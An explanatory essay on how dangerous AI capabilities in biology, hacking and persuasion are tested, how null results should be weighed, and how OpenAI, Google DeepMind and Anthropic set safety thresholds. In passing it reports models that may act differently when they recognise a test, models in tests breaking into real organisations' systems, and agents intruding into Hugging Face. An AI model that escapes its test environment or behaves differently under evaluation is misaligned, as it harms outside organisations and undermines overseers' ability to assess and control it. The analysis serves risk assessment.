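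The models in the trial often gave wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had chosen correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right pieces despite bad advice may also have been more careful at the bench. The improvement in advice was also measured only on screen, and only a new trial can show whether it leads to more successes.

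There is other evidence that the risk has changed since 2025. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk.

The trial was easier than a real project in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials, and completed separate tasks instead of one continuous project. But a malicious group might have more time than the trial's eight weeks, and might include someone with training. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case.

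### When a test understates the risk

Weak elicitation can cause a test to miss a capability. In Zhang's study, models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting the best out of the models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. That may not have mattered much, since those who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

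A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 more often suspects it is being tested. This makes a low score weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability, though the report doesn't show that the model hides any. Even a sound result can soon be out of date, as the rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores showed.

Discounting the tests would have been a mistake in the case of hacking. Much of the evidence that AI models could hack came from exercises in closed or simulated environments, and one could reasonably object that real networks are messier. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models taking such tests had broken into real organisations' systems, which were outside the test environments and had not been simplified for a test.

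The intrusions show that the skill can transfer to real systems, but without a count of the failures, we can't tell how often an attempt would succeed. The models may also have had more computing power and fewer restrictions than an ordinary customer would get, so a criminal with a subscription might have less success. Even a few real intrusions still matter to a risk assessor, because an unreliable hacking tool can do serious damage even if it works only once.

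### A worked example

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a dangerous capability is mature. Researchers then run a trial and find no effect. They would get this result 20% of the time if the capability were mature, because trials can miss real effects, and 90% of the time if it were not.

Out of 1,000 such situations, the capability would be mature in 300, and the trial would find no effect in 60 of them. It would be immature in 700, and the trial would find no effect in 630. The chance that the capability is mature, given that the trial found nothing, is therefore

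60 / (60 + 630) ≈ 0.087, or about 9%.

Suppose safeguards cost $5 million and would prevent a $100 million loss that is certain if the capability is mature. The probability that it is mature is 0.087, so the expected loss without safeguards is 0.087 × $100 million = $8.7 million. The safeguards are still worth buying, even though the trial was reassuring and the capability is probably not mature.

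The safeguards are no longer worth their cost once the chance that the capability is mature falls below 5%, which is their cost divided by the loss. A trial that missed a mature capability only 10% of the time, instead of 20%, would lower that chance to 30 / (30 + 630), or about 4.5%, and the expected loss would then be less than the cost of the safeguards.

The biology trial was much less able to detect a mature capability than the invented one. If "mature" means that AI doubles a novice's odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would miss a mature capability about 64% of the time. If it would also find no effect 95% of the time when there is none, its null result lowers a 30% chance that the capability is mature only to about 22%. If "mature" means that AI triples the odds, the chance falls to about 11%. Either way, the safeguards in the example would still be worthwhile.

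If a second trial like the invented one also found nothing, the chance would fall from 9% to about 2%, assuming the two trials' errors are independent. If both used the same weak prompts, they could easily miss the same capability, and the second trial would add little evidence.

The calculation also treats a capability as either mature or not, and assumes that a mature one always leads to the loss. If it led to the loss only one time in ten, because few people wanted to misuse it, the expected loss after the first trial would be 0.87 and the safeguards would not be worth their cost. Whether the safeguards are worthwhile therefore depends as much on attackers' behavior as on the model's capabilities.

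### Asking experts to turn scores into risks

A benchmark score doesn't measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. In their safety policies, developers mostly avoid this problem by setting thresholds for capabilities rather than for expected harm. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried to estimate expected harm by asking experts to infer it from benchmark scores.

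Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, started with one step of one scenario, in which a criminal group creates malware to attack a large company. Forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, a hacking benchmark, that had taken the fastest human teams from 7 minutes to five and a half hours to solve. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest its AI model could solve. They then discussed and revised their estimates.

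The experts put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve nearly all of the benchmark. But only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded answers from two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The experts also saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some said this inclined them to raise their estimate each time.

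The experts worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions from the same information. One thought a model able to solve hard technical puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought puzzles reveal little about real malware, which involves many connected problems, and gave much lower estimates. Testing a model on more puzzles wouldn't settle this, because the groups disagree about what the puzzles measure. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies as a more direct measure.

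SaferAI later extended the approach to whole attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the risk.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI.
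4. Choose indicators of what AI can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change at a given score, and how sure they are.
6. Combine the answers by drawing random values from the experts' ranges many times, which gives a range of possible losses.

In its simplest form, the calculation is

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

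For example, suppose 100 groups each make five attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI increases the number of groups by 10%, the attempts per group by 20% and the damage per success by 10%, and raises the chance of success to 3%, the expected damage more than doubles to about $22 million a year, although no single change looks dramatic.

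Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the four estimates is off by a factor of two in the same direction, their product is off by a factor of 16. Independent errors would partly cancel, typically reducing this to about a factor of four. But experts who share a mistaken view of AI won't make independent errors.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven, they estimated more damage with the AI systems of the time than without AI, and more still with systems that could do every task in the two benchmarks used. No single quantity accounted for most of the increase, and AI did not consistently favour either skilled or unskilled attackers.

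These results are tentative. A panel of nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. In the scenario that both assessed, the simulated experts estimated a lower total risk than the human experts did, and with more certainty. A narrow range from simulated experts may therefore reflect overconfidence rather than good evidence. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions for now.

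They argue that numbers are still useful because others can check them. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and the yearly figures show no increase, its makers know they need to revise it, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is hard to refute. This is a good argument for publishing the estimates, but there is little data so far on harm caused by AI, and an absence of harm could also mean that the safeguards worked.

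### Can precaution justify anything?

One objection to this way of deciding is that it can justify almost any precaution, because an assessor who wants a safeguard can always imagine a larger loss. If the loss in the worked example were a million instead of 100, a one-in-100,000 chance that the capability is mature would justify spending 5, and no trial could rule out a chance that small.

Part of the answer is to count all the costs of a safeguard. If it costs 5 to run and also blocks research worth 4, the total cost is 9. That is more than the expected loss of 8.7, so the safeguard is not justified on these numbers.

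Assessors can also state in advance which evidence would change their decision. In the worked example, they could agree to drop the safeguards if a good enough trial found no effect. If they are worried about a doubling of the odds, and the success rate without AI is about as low as in the biology trial, they would need roughly 440 people in each group to bring the chance below 5%, nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Agreeing to this condition concedes little if nobody can afford a trial that large, so it may be better to choose an outcome that more people reach, such as an intermediate step, because the trial could then be smaller.

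Another response is to have each precaution expire on a set date unless someone makes the case for renewing it. This keeps a temporary measure from becoming permanent through neglect, although renewal can become a formality if nobody pays for new tests.

Reassuring results should expire too. Suppose two trials have lowered the estimated chance that a capability is mature to 2%, so the assessor drops the safeguards. If each month then brings a 1% chance that a new model makes the capability mature, the total chance passes 5% again after about three months. Hong and colleagues similarly conclude that biosecurity policy needs continuous testing and can't be settled once on the basis of current models.

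These replies work well when the estimated chance is a few percent and a trial can change the estimate. They don't help much with a one-in-100,000 chance of an enormous loss, because no feasible trial can distinguish it from a chance a hundred times smaller. An assessor can still defend a cheap, easily reversed precaution against such a loss, but the calculation alone doesn't justify an expensive one.

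## What do developers and governments decide when the tests do not settle the matter?

Leading AI developers have published safety policies that describe dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards if tests show signs that a model has them. The developers rarely calculate expected losses as in the worked example. When the signs are ambiguous, they have to decide whether to apply the safeguards anyway, and they have decided very differently for hacking and for persuasion.

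### How a capability threshold works

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. One common element is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless its developer added protections.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) first describes each threshold in words. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it enables people with only basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat, by giving them meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

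OpenAI can't directly test whether a model would help novices make a weapon, because that would mean letting them try. It uses automated tests instead, including questions about fixing problems in the laboratory, and decides beforehand what score would suggest that a model may have reached the threshold. Testers use the best available software and a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker would also try to get around refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a model. If the scores are inconclusive, the company can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts.

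A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's top management makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold needs them during development, because criminals could steal it or it could do harm on its own.

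The decision depends largely on what a developer counts as adequate safeguards. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, argues in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the policy is better structured than its predecessor but isn't much of a commitment, because OpenAI doesn't state how sure it must be that the safeguards work. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the competitor. Two companies with the same policy and the same test scores could therefore reach different decisions.

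### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023. A model would have reached the Critical threshold in that version if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their interests, as quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Even the models that beat champion debaters were far from that threshold, since they won over fewer than half of the people who had opposed a policy.

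By April 2025, OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI then removed the category. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report that the company would stop assessing models for persuasion before release and instead rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people use the models. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three substitutes: its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

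OpenAI gave two reasons for not tracking persuasion under its framework. It believes that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, such as laws on labelling the origin of AI-made content. It also said that persuasion does not meet the framework's criteria, which require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.

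OpenAI didn't specify which criteria persuasion fails. Persuasion seems to meet the measurability criterion, because researchers have measured it in tens of thousands of conversations. It should also meet the novelty criterion, since OpenAI counts a harm as new if nobody could previously have caused it at that scale or cost, and an AI can hold a persuasive conversation for a few cents.

Severity is a much better reason. A persuasive model might contribute to a war, or to people refusing treatment in an epidemic, but many other causes would be involved, and no experiment has come close to showing such an effect. The last criterion, whether the harm is immediate or irreversible, is harder to apply. Most of the change in people's opinions fades within months, so that change does not meet the criterion, but an election result stands even if voters go back to their old opinions a month later.

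Mowshowitz accepts that dealing with persuasion partly requires a response from society, but denies that this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. He also reports output from o3, an OpenAI model, that described the company's argument as coherent but unconvincing and recommended making persuasion at least a "Research Category". Research Categories are OpenAI's second list, for capabilities that may cause severe harm but don't meet all five criteria. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to that list in the same revision.

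The recommendation is sensible, because the list seems designed for such doubtful cases. OpenAI says it still studies how persuasive its models are, so the practical difference may be small. But if persuasion were a Research Category, the Safety Advisory Group would receive the results and consider whether to change the company's practices, and OpenAI would publish summaries where it could.

### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

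Google DeepMind made the opposite decision five months later and added a new threshold. A model reaches it if people could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Before releasing a model that reaches any of its critical thresholds, the company reviews a detailed analysis of how it has reduced the risk to a manageable level.

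Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation as one of four areas in which future models may pose severe risks. King describes the experiments in Britain, the United States and India as the foundation for the company's manipulation tests, including those of Gemini 3 Pro. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold for manipulation.

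The company has to go well beyond the experiments to reach such a conclusion. The experiments can show whether a model changes beliefs more than a set of cards does, but somebody has to decide whether the difference is "substantial". No experiment measured whether harm on a severe scale would follow, which depends on who would misuse the model and how many people they could reach.

A test like this is better for detecting change than for showing that a model has reached the threshold. If the next model persuades people no better than the last one, and the last one did no serious harm, the company has some reason for confidence. If the next model does much better, the company has a reason to investigate but still doesn't know how dangerous the model is.

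King, of Google DeepMind, acknowledges that the manipulation threshold is exploratory and that the laboratory results don't necessarily predict behaviour outside the laboratory. In April 2026, the company added "tracked capability levels" in some areas, meant to catch less extreme risks sooner. It kept manipulation among the forms of misuse in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, and King says the next tests will cover audio, video and models that act on their own.

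### Europe's list, and Anthropic's

Developers can follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model. METR (2025) wrote a model safety policy, based largely on the code, under which a developer would assess all four.

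The code brought manipulation back into OpenAI's published policies, though without a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet European and Californian requirements, covers the same four risks. It also sets a lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework, and includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

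Listing a risk can oblige a company to explain how it handles it without making the company set a limit. This may still be useful, because a regulator or journalist can now ask OpenAI what its monitoring has found.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the version in METR's comparison, had no threshold for persuasion. In practice, Anthropic handles political manipulation much as OpenAI does, by looking for influence operations among its users and shutting them down.

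The persuasion results of 2026 don't seem to have changed these policies much. Google DeepMind made its April revision before the results of the contest between AI models and expert persuaders came out. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to the growing danger from models that can hack. OpenAI did revise the Model Spec in October. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should now help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. OpenAI admitted that its models don't yet fully do what the Model Spec describes.

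### Acting on a threshold before anyone proves it

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a computer to carry out tasks, and treated it as having High capability in biology. The company had no definite proof that the system could help a novice make a weapon, but it applied a rule that it describes in the *Frontier Governance Framework*: if it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it.

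This rule suits tests that developers can run cheaply. A model that can't answer basic questions about growing a virus almost certainly can't guide a novice through the whole process, but a model that answers them all may still be of little help in a laboratory. So when a model does well on these tests, someone has to decide what to assume until better evidence arrives.

Under the framework, the High rating required OpenAI to have stronger security and safeguards against misuse before releasing the system. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had begun preparing in June 2025 by strengthening safeguards, expanding tests and working with outside experts.

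It is still unclear whether that rating was correct. The laboratory trial with beginners, which used the best models from about the same time, found no clear benefit from AI but was too small to rule out a substantial one. If the rating was a mistake, it mostly made extra work for OpenAI and may have kept some students and researchers from getting answers to harmless questions.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical in 25 days

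A year later, OpenAI applied the same rule to hacking, with more drastic consequences, while developing the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. Under the framework, a model has Critical cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

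On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met this description. It had reached the conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It immediately introduced these measures:

- It paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.
- It monitored the model's reasoning and actions whenever the model worked as an agent, including during training.
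- It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of the model's files against theft.
- It arranged for government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

OpenAI also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, but largely because of a separate incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. If the system detected a probable violation of an important security boundary, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

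On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had Critical capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that use known flaws. The company suspected contamination, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, a part of Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's previous model, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests run by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

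These demonstrations took place on real software, so they are much closer than any exam score to what the threshold describes. But the published examples cover only a few programs, and the definition requires "many" important systems. Even if OpenAI tested others, deciding whether the threshold was met still took some judgement, despite the strong evidence.

Two days later, the company released Astra with restrictions. In a test of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Because some attempts still got past its refusals, OpenAI added other safeguards, including software that detects suspicious use, and initially gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. In November, it gave a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, the same rating and released it to vetted customers, according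 to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

The precaution worked in that stricter controls were already in place when the evidence became clear, but OpenAI had not finished preparing for such a model. In 2025, it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and that it would halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. On 18 August, eleven days after the first announcement, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and some work on Astra was continuing under the new controls. OpenAI can reply that it specified the safeguards as it went and paused whatever did not meet them, but it was still writing some of the rules it had promised to follow while they applied.

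OpenAI has since made caution more routine. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before release. It has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

### Could the same rule apply to persuasion?

A developer could in principle treat a model as dangerously manipulative whenever tests can't rule this out, but that standard is useful only if some feasible test result would rule it out. No ethical test could do that for a strong model. Google DeepMind, for example, can't ethically test whether Gemini could talk people out of their savings. Under a strict version of the standard, developers would therefore have to treat every fluent chatbot as dangerously manipulative.

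The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote with the support of many governments, calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on early evidence may adopt measures that don't work, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people unprotected. Tests don't resolve this dilemma because AI systems perform differently in tests than in real use.

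Bengio and colleagues found that AI-written content could change beliefs in experiments about as effectively as human writing, and that real cases of AI manipulation were documented but not widespread. The first finding now looks too cautious for typed conversations, where AI has since been more persuasive than well-paid experts. The second has held up better. Developers have since reported more influence operations, and American campaigns have begun using AI to text voters, but neither development shows that many people changed their minds.

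### A threshold or rules for use?

People who want a threshold for persuasion can argue that testing before release is cheap. Paying 1,000 participants £12 an hour for a 14-minute conversation would cost about £2,800. That many participants, with 500 in each group, would be enough to measure a model's immediate effect to within about two and a half points under the assumptions of the invented example at the start. A biology trial costs far more and may still leave the main question unanswered.

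Rules for use bind only people who use a model on its developer's terms. Anyone can download an open model and run it privately, and Hackenburg and colleagues made a small one as persuasive as GPT-4o. A threshold at OpenAI would not have prevented that. But a company deciding whether to publish an open model has a particularly good reason to test it first, because it can't monitor the model or withdraw it afterwards.

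The main counterargument is that political harm depends more on reach than on skill. In the example of the campaign that contacted a million people, doubling the number of conversations helped more than replacing human persuaders with AI. Testers can't know before release how many conversations a campaign will hold, but a developer that monitors its service might notice one customer holding 20,000. An election law can also apply to a campaign no matter whose model it uses. Some evidence supports disclosure too, since British participants changed their views less when they knew the chatbot intended to persuade them.

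It is also hard to decide which safeguard a threshold should trigger. OpenAI can reserve advanced hacking tools for vetted security experts because most people don't need them. But the models in the experiments persuaded people largely by giving them relevant claims, which most people want from a chatbot. A model trained to persuade less might also explain less, or be worse at talking someone out of a conspiracy theory.

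This objection is weaker against safeguards that target a model's willingness to mislead. GPT-5.2 usually argued against conspiracy theories even when researchers told it to promote them, while several other models complied. A developer can train a model to resist such instructions, and check that it does before release, without making it less informative. One reason to check is that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, its rules for how they should behave.

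For political persuasion, rules about use, disclosure and campaigning seem the better main safeguard at present. The lasting effect of a conversation is about two points, few voters will have such a conversation, and nothing measured so far comes near OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But developers shouldn't give up testing before release. If a new model moved opinions twice as far as the last one, its developer should know that before millions of people use it. Monitoring can't easily reveal such a change, because a company rarely learns what people come to believe after reading its model's output.

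Election law also does not protect a lonely man whom a chatbot gradually persuades to hand over his savings. A 14-minute test would probably miss that danger, and monitoring designed to detect large campaigns might show only one customer who chats a lot.
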